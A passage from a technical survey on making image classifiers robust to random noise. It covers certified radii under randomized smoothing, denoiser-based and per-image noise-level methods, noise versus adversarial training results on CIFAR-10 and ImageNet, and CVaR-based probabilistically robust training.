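Researchers often summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero. This average can hide a loss of accuracy. In the table, it is almost the same at $\sigma=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, but accuracy, calculated by dividing it by the average radius of correct answers, falls from about 64% to 47%. The images still classified correctly at $\sigma=1$ have larger radii, which offset the zeros from the additional errors.

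The average radius rewards gains on easy images more because $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ rises steeply as $p$ approaches one. At $\sigma=0.5$, raising the winning share on an easy image from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.38 to its radius. On a hard two-class image, raising the correct class's share from 40% to 60% corrects a wrong answer but adds only 0.13. A training method can therefore improve its average by becoming more confident on images it already classifies correctly, while neglecting those it narrowly gets wrong.

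The extreme case is a classifier that gives every image the same answer, as Jeong and Shin's did when the consistency weight was too large. With ten equally common classes and 100,000 votes, its average certified radius is $0.38\sigma$. At $\sigma=3$ that is 1.14, more than twice the best average in the table. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii, including zero, makes such a classifier easy to spot, because it classifies only 10% of images correctly.

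### Removing the noise before classification

Cleaning up each noisy copy before classifying it can avoid most of the accuracy loss. A denoiser followed by a classifier is itself a classifier, so the guarantee still applies with the pair as the base classifier. The denoiser can be an existing diffusion model, which is an image generator that has learned to estimate the noise in a picture. The classifier doesn't need to have been trained on noisy images.

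*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested this combination with existing models. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.25$, it had higher clean accuracy than Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained network (86.6% versus 77%) and higher certified accuracy at radius 0.5 (57.0% versus 42%). At $\sigma=0.5$, clean accuracy was 73.5% versus 66%. At $\sigma=1$, clean accuracy was only slightly higher (48.0% versus 47%), and certified accuracy at radius 1 was lower (19.3% versus 22%).

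The gains were larger on ImageNet. At $\sigma=0.5$, clean accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 57%, and certified accuracy at radius 1 was 52.4%, compared with 37%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the denoiser, because the ImageNet classifier had 305 million adjustable weights and the diffusion model another 552 million, far more than the network Cohen and colleagues used. However, Sun and colleagues counted 10,000 votes per image rather than 100,000, which slightly shortens the certified radii.

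The weak results at high noise have a plausible cause in the denoiser's mistakes. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the denoised image as

$$x+\sigma(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise actually drawn, scaled to a standard deviation of one, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the diffusion model's estimate. Any error in the estimate stays in the image, multiplied by $\sigma$. In their test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised images grew steadily with the noise level. A classifier that has trained only on clean images therefore receives inputs of an unfamiliar kind.

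A better denoiser can't remove this mismatch entirely. When several clean images could have produced the same noisy one, the estimate with the smallest squared error is their average, which may resemble none of them. In the earlier example of a rare class B between two groups of class A, about 70% of noisy inputs at zero come from class A when $\sigma=0.6$. By symmetry, the average of the clean inputs that could have produced them is zero, where the clean-optimal classifier predicts B. The denoiser and classifier together are therefore wrong on about 70% of these inputs, even though each is the best possible for its own task.

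Hedayatnia and colleagues leave the diffusion model unchanged and retrain the classifier on its output. For each training image, they draw random noise, adjust it in small steps to make the denoised image harder to classify, and train the classifier on that denoised image. They report higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their method brings back a form of noise training, but on images from which the diffusion model has already removed most of the noise.

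### A noise level for each image

The noise level that gives the longest radius varies from image to image, so a single $\sigma$ is a compromise. But if $\sigma$ is chosen separately for each image, an attacker could perturb the image in a way that changes the choice, and the standard guarantee assumes that $\sigma$ stays the same.

Sun and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if $\sigma$ is constant within the certified radius. They ensure this with a second smoothed classifier whose classes are the available noise levels. It chooses a level by vote and certifies a radius within which that choice cannot change. The main classifier then votes at the chosen level and computes its own radius. The final answer is certified within the smaller of the two radii. Each vote may fail with probability 0.05%, so the total chance of error is at most 0.1%.

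To train the chooser, they calculate the radius of each training image at every available level, using only 100 votes. When an image has similar radii at several levels, they spread its label over those levels, so the chooser is penalized only slightly for picking one that is nearly the best. They also add Jeong and Shin's consistency loss, because an unstable choice would limit the final radius.

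The table compares this method with fixed noise levels on CIFAR-10. All four rows use the same denoiser and the same classifier without further training, and show certified accuracy in percent:

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Chosen for each image | 68.3 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 |

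Compared with fixing the noise level at $\sigma=1$, choosing it for each image recovers 20 points of clean accuracy and loses one to three points at the largest radii. But a fixed level of 0.5 does better than choosing per image at every radius up to 1.5. A perfect chooser would match or beat every fixed level at every radius, so the shortfall comes from the chooser either picking the wrong level or failing to certify its choice to a large enough radius. Choosing well is hard because the chooser has to vote at a noise level at least as high as the highest one it can choose. Otherwise, its own certified radius would limit the result.

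Training the main classifier further at the chosen noise levels raised clean accuracy to 70.5% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 45.3%. Multiscale, an earlier method that picks the largest noise level able to certify an image, scored 76.5% and 39.2%. Sun and colleagues report a 15.6% lead at radius 0.5, which is a relative gain of about 6 percentage points. On ImageNet, their method scored 74.0% on clean images and 48.0% at radius 1, compared with 75.0% and 41.0% for Multiscale. At radius 2, Multiscale led by 25.2% to 17.0%. The second vote increased certification time by about 60%.

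### Certification without noise training or many votes

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues try to avoid both noise training and repeated runs of the network. They run the network once on the clean image and treat the network as approximately linear near that image. This gives a Gaussian approximation to how the logits vary under noise, which they convert into a distribution over class probabilities. They draw 100,000 samples from that distribution, count how often each class has the highest probability, and put the resulting share into the formula for the radius.

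For CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$, they report 85.4% accuracy at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1 with a network trained without noise. Certification took 0.7 seconds per image instead of 9.8. But when they ran the same kind of network on real noisy copies, the vote was 8.4% accurate and certified nothing at radius 1. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee requires a lower bound on the winning class's share of these real votes. The faster method samples from an approximation instead, and taking more samples cannot correct an error in the approximation.

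The approximation is also least reliable at high noise levels, where the method most depends on it. A linear model of the network is accurate for small displacements, but noise at $\sigma=0.5$ moves the image a long way. The paper's bound on the approximation error also holds only if noise changes the logits slightly. The method's radii are therefore estimates, without the guarantee that counting votes provides, and its high accuracy does not show that certification can work without noise training.

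Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the number of votes and acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee. They replace the count with a test that takes little compute, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They use unlabelled images to set the threshold so that, on average over future inputs, the test approves an attack-altered answer at most 5% of the time. The guarantee does not hold for each image separately, and the failures could be concentrated in one class.

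On ImageNet at $\sigma=0.5$ and a radius of 0.14, the standard method certified 70.1% of images, using 50 runs of the network to choose each answer and 1,950 more to certify it. With the single-run test, 56.1% of images passed after the same 50 runs. Using the full count on the images that failed raised the total to 72.4%, with an average of 779 runs per image. This saves computing time, but the answers still come from a vote over noisy copies, so the noise lowers clean accuracy as much as before.

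## Measured accuracy on clean, noisy and attacked inputs

Many applications run a network only once per input because voting over noisy copies takes too long. Noise training then has to improve that single prediction, without a vote to make up for accuracy lost on clean inputs. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods under these conditions, using ten network designs and seven image datasets.

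### Three ways of training one network

The most detailed results are for ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 12 million weights, on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues measure noise by the most it can change any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise training and adversarial training both used a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. For each training image, noise training drew one random perturbation, while adversarial training ran ten steps of PGD. The tests used 100 noisy copies of each image, with noise of up to 0.12.

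Multiplying the published noise scores by clean accuracy, to count all test images, gives the percentage of cases in which the network is right both with and without noise. For Gaussian noise, the results are:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 91.2 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 29.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3 | 92.6 | 86.1 | 77.8 | 65.8 |
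| PGD | 83.8 | 83.4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 76.7 |

At noise size 0.03, noise training lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raises accuracy on noisy images by only 1.4. The gain on noisy images rises to 27 points at 0.08 and 37 at 0.12. PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 11 points, but its accuracy hardly falls as the noise grows, and it overtakes noise training between 0.08 and 0.10.

These products omit the wrong answers that noise corrects. The omission matters most for the PGD-trained network, which gets 16.2% of clean images wrong. To match the noise-trained network at 0.08, it would need noise to correct nearly a third of those mistakes, but noise of that size changes only 3.3% of its correct answers. At 0.10 the two networks are only 1.4 points apart, so corrections could reverse their order.

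Average accuracy can hide images that a network often misclassifies, so Zhang and colleagues also report the share of images that a network gets right on at least 99% of noisy copies. Under mild uniform noise (size 0.03), training on uniform noise also leads by this stricter measure, with 89.4% of all test images, compared with 85.2% for ordinary training and 82.2% for PGD training.

### Does adversarial training give noise robustness for free?

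Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally makes classifiers robust to noise as well, and tentatively suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random noise. This is reasonable for someone who has to defend against attacks anyway, since the resistance to noise then requires no further training.

Adversarial training has substantial drawbacks for someone concerned only with noise. At size 0.03, the PGD-trained network does worse on noisy images than the ordinary network, which had no protection. PGD training also took 30 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 3 seconds each for ordinary and noise training.

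Part of the accuracy loss comes from poor generalisation. At size 0.03, the published gap between accuracy on noisy training images and noisy test images is 5.7 points for noise training and 11.2 for PGD training. These gaps apparently cover all images, because adding them to the published test scores, which are above 99%, would give more than 100%. The two networks therefore score about 98% and 95% on noisy training images. The larger generalisation gap of the PGD-trained network accounts for more than half of the 9-point difference between them on test images.

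PGD training's advantage under strong noise also depends on how weak the training noise was. The noise-trained network's training noise went up to only 0.03, a quarter of the largest test size. In the DiGN experiments, a different network trained on Gaussian noise with $\sigma$ up to 0.2 averaged 90.1% on noisy CIFAR-10 images. The test noise differed, but the result suggests that stronger training noise could remove much of PGD training's advantage.

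The accuracy lost through adversarial training depends on the size of the attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, reduced the limit on attack size from 8/255 to 1/255 and kept 93.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. On the 15 distortions that Hendrycks and colleagues used to test AugMix, training with the smaller attacks gave 82.7% accuracy and training with the larger ones gave 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training. Much of the accuracy loss in PRBench may therefore come from training models to resist strong attacks, which is not necessary for resisting random noise.

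The ranking changes again for vision transformers that had already learned from other images before training on CIFAR-10. The table shows clean accuracy and, after the slash, the recomputed accuracy under uniform noise of size 0.12:

| Network | Ordinary | Uniform noise training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.9 / 44.6 | 94.2 / 66.4 | 83.8 / 79.5 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 95.9 / 70.2 | 95.6 / 74.6 | 77.8 / 75.0 |
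| DeiT-Small | 97.3 / 81.4 | 96.7 / 85.1 | 86.2 / 83.3 |
| ViT-Small | 95.1 / 81.7 | 94.8 / 83.8 | 82.6 / 80.3 |
| ViT-Base | 98.3 / 80.3 | 98.0 / 86.2 | 87.4 / 84.6 |
| ViT-Large | 98.5 / 86.7 | 98.0 / 89.1 | 87.9 / 85.6 |

Noise training beats PGD training on four of the five transformers, even at the strongest noise. It lowers their clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points, while PGD training lowers it by between 11 and 18. For ViT-Large, ordinary training also beats PGD training. The pretrained networks already classify noisy inputs well, so adversarial training has less room to improve them.

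Zhang and colleagues narrowed the difference with a better form of adversarial training, which searches for perturbations in the same way as TRADES but trains on them with cross-entropy. On ResNet-18, it reached 87.6% accuracy on clean inputs and 82.9% under uniform noise of size 0.12. On the transformers, it did clearly better than noise training on DeiT-Tiny and slightly better on ViT-Base, matched it on DeiT-Small, and did worse on the other two.

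### Why noise training gives little protection from attacks

With attacks of size 8/255, the ResNet-18 trained on uniform noise has an accuracy of 0.05% under 20-step PGD and zero under AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks. The PGD-trained network has an accuracy of 49.5% under PGD and 46.3% under AutoAttack. None of the noise-trained transformers exceeds 1.4% under 20-step PGD.

The flat-boundary distance from Ford and colleagues, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ for an error rate $\mu$, explains how a network can do so well under noise and so badly under attack. On images that the Gaussian-trained ResNet-18 classifies correctly, noise of size 0.03 causes an error 0.77% of the time on average. Noise with a limit of 8/255 has a standard deviation of at most 0.031, so for an image with this error rate the boundary is at most

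$$0.031\times\Phi^{-1}(0.9923)\approx0.031\times2.42\approx0.076$$

away. An attacker can change all 3,072 pixel values by 0.031, each in the more harmful direction. If the entries of the vector perpendicular to the boundary follow a normal distribution, these changes move the image about 1.39 towards the boundary, 18 times as far as necessary.

Lowering the error rate further hardly helps. Even if the network misclassified only one in a billion noisy copies, the boundary would be at most 0.19 away. To be beyond the attacker's reach, the boundary would have to be 44 standard deviations of the noise away, and the corresponding error rate is far too small to measure by sampling.

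Real boundaries are curved, but a similar limit applies to noisy copies whatever the shape of the boundary. If a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of an image's noisy copies wrong, and $\mu$ is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the copies lie within $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ of an error. For the median distance to reach 0.5 at $\sigma=0.1$, the error rate must be below about three in ten million. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy. For all five networks they tested, the distances to errors that they found were already close to the limit.

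The inequality does not limit the distance from the clean image, so a network can resist small attacks without improving under noise. Ford and colleagues found one such network, adversarially trained on handwritten digits. They also found that several published ImageNet defences, which had only made errors harder for attack programs to find, did not improve performance under Gaussian noise. Testing under noise requires no search for errors, so it can detect such defences with little computation.

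Noise training can still give some protection against attacks when the noise is stronger or data is plentiful. At $\sigma=0.4$, an error rate of 1% on noisy inputs would put a flat boundary 0.93 away. Ford and colleagues saw a moderate rise in adversarial accuracy after training on noise up to that level. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial image task to approximate unlimited training data. Restricting attacks to images that could occur in the task removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary between classes, where people also find the images hard to classify.

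### Noise strength and the share of noisy images

Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with strong noise ($\sigma=0.15$). It classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The network had enough capacity to fit the noisy training images, so its lower test accuracy came from generalising less well to new images.

Training at a single noise level can also make a network specialise in that level. Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with $\sigma=0.05$ noise on every image, then measured its loss on 1,000 test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and higher for cleaner and noisier images. This is consistent with the fact that training at one fixed level provides practically no clean images.

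Leaving half of each batch clean largely removes this problem. In the same experiments, it raised clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2% and accuracy on the 15 distortions from 80.5% to 85.0%. Kireev and colleagues also used stronger noise ($\sigma=0.1$) for the half-clean network whose loss they plotted, so the clean images may not account for the whole gain. Adversarial training did not have this problem, and mixing in clean images changed its results little.

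Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, had already protected clean accuracy by leaving half the images in each batch clean. They started from a trained ResNet-50 and tried nine noise levels. With a well-chosen level, the method beat almost every earlier defence on the ImageNet version of the distortion benchmark. Ford and colleagues had found smaller gains when they trained a different network from scratch with noise on every image.

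If a share $s$ of the training images is noisy, the average loss is

$$(1-s)\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(F(x),y\big)+s\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(F(x+\delta),y\big).$$

If a network can do well on both clean and noisy images, it lowers both terms, and the exact value of $s$ matters little. When lowering one term raises the other, $s$ sets the balance. In the earlier example of a rare class between two common ones, with $\sigma=0.6$, one classifier is right on 100% of clean and 85.3% of noisy inputs, and another is right on 90% of both. The first has the higher average accuracy as long as fewer than about 68% of the inputs are noisy, so half-clean training would favour it, while training on noise alone favours the second.

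Adding noise to a small share of the training images is often enough to get most of the gain in robustness, as the Gaussian results in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) already showed. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 ten times at each of nine shares of noisy images, from 0% to 100%, and also tested other distortions. The gains levelled off at a share of about 10%. When noise turned 20% of pixels black or white, a network trained only on clean images was about 25% accurate. Including such noise in 10% to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 91% and 92% at every share.

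Training on blurred images reduced clean accuracy more than training on images with isolated black and white pixels. A network trained without blur was about 20% accurate on strongly blurred images, and blurring 10% to 20% of the training images raised this above 80%. But clean accuracy fell by around 20% as the share of blurred training images grew. Blur removes fine detail from the whole picture, whereas isolated pixels leave most of it intact.

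### Noise in patches

Noise can also be added to part of each image instead of to a share of the images. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) adds Gaussian noise only to one randomly placed square in each image. On CIFAR-10, the square is 25 pixels wide and can extend past the edge of the 32-pixel image, so it covers about two fifths of the image on average. The method draws a noise level between 0 and 1 for each image.

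The table shows clean accuracy before the slash and, after it, error on the distortion benchmark relative to an ordinary network (lower is better). For both ImageNet networks, the reference is the ordinary ResNet-50.

| Network and data | Ordinary | Noise on whole image | Noise in a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.2 / 1.00 | 94.1 / 0.89 | 96.6 / 0.80 |
| Shake-Shake, CIFAR-10 | 96.8 / 1.00 | 94.6 / 0.98 | 97.2 / 0.71 |
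| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.4 / 1.00 | 75.6 / 0.90 | 76.0 / 0.87 |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | 78.6 / 0.88 | 78.7 / 0.80 | 78.7 / 0.74 |

On CIFAR-10, adding noise to the whole image lowers clean accuracy by two points, while adding it only to patches raises clean accuracy slightly and also reduces the error on distorted images. On ImageNet, the smaller network still loses 0.4 points of clean accuracy with patches. The larger network loses none, even with noise on the whole image, as long as $\sigma$ is at most 0.1; raising the limit to 0.2 lowers its clean accuracy by 0.5 points. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues chose the settings most robust to noise among those that kept clean accuracy above a set threshold, which favours methods with many settings to try.

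They trace the difference to fine detail. Noise on the whole image teaches a network to ignore rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, which contain both noise and useful texture. When they tested on images reduced to this fine detail, the network trained on fully noisy images did badly, while the patch-trained network did about as well as an ordinary one. The clean pixels outside the patch apparently keep fine detail useful during training.

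The method also works for object detection. On clean COCO images, training with noise patches raised a detector's average precision from 33.2 to 34.2, while training with noise on the whole image lowered it to 29.3. With test noise of $\sigma=0.25$, both methods scored 26.1, compared with 11.6 for ordinary training.

*DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) preserves clean accuracy in another way, by adding noise to each training image and partly removing it with one step of a diffusion model. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with these extra images had a clean accuracy of 75.95%, compared with 76.15% without them. Its accuracy on the most severe distortions rose from 17.9% to 20.9%, which is a modest gain, but the training did not include those distortions.

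### Transfer to other kinds of noise and distortion

The benefits of noise training carry over well between kinds of noise that change each pixel independently. Zhang and colleagues tested networks trained on uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise under all three. The table gives the recomputed percentages for ResNet-18 at size 0.12:

| Training | Uniform test noise | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
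| Ordinary | 44.6 | 29.0 | 28.3 |
| Uniform noise | 66.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 79.6 | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| Laplace noise | 79.0 | 62.2 | 61.0 |
| PGD | 79.5 | 76.7 | 76.5 |

Of the three noise methods, training on Gaussian noise works best under every kind of test noise, and training on uniform noise works worst, even under uniform noise. The strength of the training noise probably explains this. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.58 times its limit. Gaussian noise drawn with a standard deviation equal to the limit, then clipped to that limit, ends up with a standard deviation of 0.72 times the limit. The ordinary network's accuracy is consistent with this explanation, at 61.88% under Gaussian noise of size 0.08 and 61.65% under uniform noise of size 0.10, both of which have a standard deviation of about 0.058.

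Transfer to other distortions is less reliable. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise with $\sigma$ up to 0.4 and measured its accuracy, in percent, averaged over five strengths of each distortion:

| Distortion | Ordinary | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 |
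| JPEG compression | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Low contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 |
| Gaussian noise, then JPEG compression | 36.6 | 40.3 |

Noise training improves accuracy on blurred and compressed images but lowers it on foggy and low-contrast ones. This may be because fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels, and noise training teaches a network to ignore small differences. Adversarial training has the same weakness. On CIFAR-10 images with the lowest contrast, an adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one.

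The benefit of noise training can be narrow, as the last row shows. It improves accuracy on noisy images by 27 points, but by less than 4 points when the same images are saved as JPEG files. Compression changes the noise in ways that people can hardly see, so that it no longer matches the independent noise used in training.

Experiments disagree about how training on noise affects average accuracy on other distortions. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues removed the three kinds of noise from the CIFAR-10 benchmark and found that training with noise on the whole image left the Wide ResNet's error almost unchanged and raised the Shake-Shake network's by 11%. Training with noise in patches lowered their errors by 14% and 22%, respectively. Kireev and colleagues also found that training on Gaussian noise reduced accuracy on weather effects and on digital distortions such as compression. But Rusak and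 colleagues, who kept half of each training batch clean, reported gains on distortions other than noise. The clean images may explain the difference, but the networks and data also differed.

Kireev and colleagues also tested whether noise training and adversarial training help because both penalise steep gradients. Training with an explicit gradient penalty brought only a limited improvement, so the penalty could not explain the gains from either method. The weak-noise approximation evidently leaves out much of the effect of noise at the levels that work best.

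Nearly all measurements of noise training use images, although Ballyk and colleagues used brain recordings. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) test networks on medical records as well as handwritten digits. They scale the noise to the spread of each measurement and leave categories such as sex unchanged, since a small random change to a category has no clear meaning. They add noise only at test time, so their experiments measure how sensitive ordinary networks are to noise but don't test whether noise training would help.

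## Training on the worst of the random perturbations

Noise training minimises the average loss over random perturbations, which can be low even when a few perturbations cause serious errors. Adversarial training minimises the largest loss over all perturbations within a limit, which depends on a single perturbation, however unlikely it is to occur by chance. Several training methods minimise a quantity in between, such as the average loss over the worst 5% of random perturbations.

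### Being right on most perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set a target for each input. A classifier $f$ is probabilistically robust at an input if it gives the correct label on at least a share $1-\rho$ of random perturbations. Training should then minimise the share of inputs that miss the target:

$$P_{(x,y)}\Big[P_\delta\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\big)>\rho\Big].$$

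Two classifiers with the same noisy accuracy can differ in this share. Suppose both have 95% noisy accuracy. The first is wrong on 5% of the noisy copies of every image, so at $\rho=0.01$ it misses the target on every image. The second is wrong on every copy of 5% of the images and always right on the rest, so it meets the target on 95% of images. Voting over noisy copies would correct all of the first classifier's errors but none of the second's.

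Counting missed targets gives no useful gradient, so training needs a loss. The direct counterpart is the level that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\rho$ of perturbations, which investors call value-at-risk. It ignores how far the loss exceeds that level, and it is hard to minimise because it is neither convex nor smooth. Robey and colleagues therefore use its tightest convex upper bound, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of perturbations:

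$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\max\big(\ell(F(x+\delta),y)-t,\;0\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

Suppose ten noisy copies of an image have losses of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.40, 1.20 and 2.80, and $\rho=0.2$. The two largest losses average 2.00. With $t=1$ in the formula, only these two losses exceed $t$, by 0.2 and 1.8. The excesses average 0.2 over the ten copies, so the result is $1+0.2/0.2=2.00$. The result is 2.5 with $t=0$ and 2.4 with $t=2$. Any $t$ between 0.40 and 1.20 gives the minimum, because it separates the worst 20% of losses from the others.

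The value-at-risk of these losses is 0.40. A loss below $\ln2\approx0.693$ guarantees a correct answer, so the classifier is right on at least eight of the ten copies and already meets the 80% target. CVaR still penalises the other two. But a CVaR below $\ln2$ guarantees that the classifier is right on at least a share $1-\rho$ of perturbations, since otherwise every loss in the worst share $\rho$ would be at least $\ln2$.

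### From noise training towards adversarial training

At $\rho=1$, the worst share includes every perturbation, so CVaR is the ordinary average loss, 0.50 in the example, and minimizing it is noise training. At $\rho=0.1$, CVaR is the largest of the ten losses, 2.80. As $\rho$ approaches zero, CVaR over the full noise distribution approaches the largest loss that the noise can produce, ignoring sets of perturbations with zero probability. If the noise covers the same set of perturbations as the attacks, this limit is practically the objective of adversarial training.

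A program that draws only a few perturbations stays far from that limit. Suppose the noise changes each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by a uniformly random amount of up to 8/255. On average, the most harmful of 20 draws moves the image only about 0.034 towards a flat decision boundary. An attacker who can also change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can typically move the image about 1.39, or 41 times as far.

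Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, had already studied the case $\rho=1$ as a training goal in its own right. They give the example of a network that reads medical scans from imperfect equipment. Such a network could resist every attack on 80% of scans and still misdiagnose many patients because it often misclassifies the other 20% under random noise. A network that classifies 95% of randomly perturbed scans correctly overall may be safer, even if it resists attacks on far fewer scans.

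Their method is noise training with one random perturbation per image, which takes no longer than ordinary training. They argue that one is enough because the errors in estimating each image's average loss largely cancel over a big dataset. CVaR needs several perturbed copies of each image to find the worst ones. With a single copy, the formula returns that copy's loss at every $\rho$ up to 1, which is the same as noise training.

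### One training step

Robey and colleagues keep a separate threshold $t$ for each image in a batch and alternate between adjusting the thresholds and training the network:

1. Draw $M$ random perturbations of each image and compute their losses.
2. Find the share of losses at or above the threshold and divide it by $\rho$. If the result exceeds 1, raise the threshold by the difference; if it is below 1, lower the threshold by the difference.
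3. Repeat these two steps $T$ times with new perturbations.
4. Hold the thresholds fixed and adjust the network's weights to reduce the average amount by which losses exceed them, divided by $\rho$.

With the ten losses above, $\rho=0.2$ and a starting threshold of 0, all the losses exceed the threshold, so it rises to $1/0.2-1=4$. It then falls to 3, 2, 1.5 and 1, where it stays because exactly two losses exceed it. The weight update uses only the two copies with those losses.

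Finding the threshold is a convex problem for any network, so the search can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global, as a search for the worst perturbation can. The threshold search also needs no gradients with respect to the image. Robey and colleagues use $M=20$ and found that increasing $T$ improved results up to about $T=10$. At those settings, the network runs 200 times per image before each weight update.

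They chose $\rho$ by cross-validation from values between 0.01 and 4, and found that larger values tended to make networks more robust to noise. They suggest that training may have been unstable at small values. But $\rho$ is a share, so values above 1 have no meaning, and with $\rho>1$ the threshold falls at every step. Once the threshold is below all the losses, every copy counts equally, and the method becomes noise training with 20 copies per image and a smaller step size. If cross-validation selected such a value, the benefit came from averaging over more copies and not from concentrating on the worst ones.

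### When the conflict with clean accuracy vanishes

If the most probable label stays the same everywhere the perturbations can reach, the clean-optimal classifier is also optimal for every $\rho$ below one half. Robey and colleagues study a case where perturbations can change the most probable label. Inputs from the two classes follow Gaussian distributions centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The perturbations are uniform in a ball of radius $\varepsilon<\lVert\mu\rVert$, and the classifier must be linear.

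For $0<\rho\le\tfrac12$, the best classifier is the one that would be best on clean inputs if each centre were closer to the origin by approximately

$$v_\rho\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho).$$

For $\rho=0$, the distance is the full $\varepsilon$. The lowest achievable share of missed targets therefore exceeds the lowest clean error by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ for any fixed positive $\rho$, but not for $\rho=0$. They prove the same result for linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

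With $\lVert\mu\rVert=2$, $\varepsilon=1$, $d=3{,}072$ and equally common classes, the lowest clean error is 2.3%. The lowest error rises to 2.5% if the classifier must be right on 99% of perturbations ($\rho=0.01$), and to 15.9% if it must be right on all of them. The same classifier is best in all three cases, so neither requirement reduces clean accuracy. If one class has 90% of the data, the best classifier for the worst case has a clean error of 1.9%, compared with 1.2% for the best classifier on clean inputs. At $\rho=0.01$, the best classifier's clean error is still 1.2%.

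The conflict vanishes because $\varepsilon$ stays fixed while the number of dimensions $d$ grows, so random perturbations move an input less and less in any particular direction. If the noise is instead Gaussian with a fixed $\sigma$, its length grows with $d$, and the centres move by $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)$ in any number of dimensions. At $\sigma=0.5$ and $\rho=0.01$, the lowest error in the balanced example is 20%, even with millions of pixels.

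A strict tolerance can also create a conflict that averaging avoids. In the earlier example of a rare class B between two points of class A, the noise-optimal classifier at $\sigma=0.3$ has 100% clean accuracy. At $\rho=0.001$, the target is to classify 99.9% of each input's noisy copies correctly. No B input can meet this target unless an A point misses it, so the best classifier meets it at the A points. It can then predict B on only about a third of B's interval, which limits its clean accuracy to about 93%.

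Robey and colleagues also compare how many training examples the two goals need. For any $\rho_0$ below one half, they construct a set of classifiers for which the worst-case goal requires a number of examples proportional to $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$. The probabilistic goal requires only a constant number when $\rho$ is between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$, as in ordinary learning. Each classifier in the set gives the same answer everywhere except in a few tiny regions of its own, which together contain at most a share $\rho_0$ of the perturbations of any input. A single error in such a region counts under the worst-case goal but not under the probabilistic one. The theorem proves that such problems exist, but not that image classification is one of them.

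### Results of training on CVaR

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The noise was uniform, with a limit of 8/255, and they tested 100 noisy copies of each image. The table gives percentages of all test images:

| Data and training | Clean | Noisy | Right on 99% of copies | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.4 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
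| CIFAR-10, noise | 94.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 1.1 |
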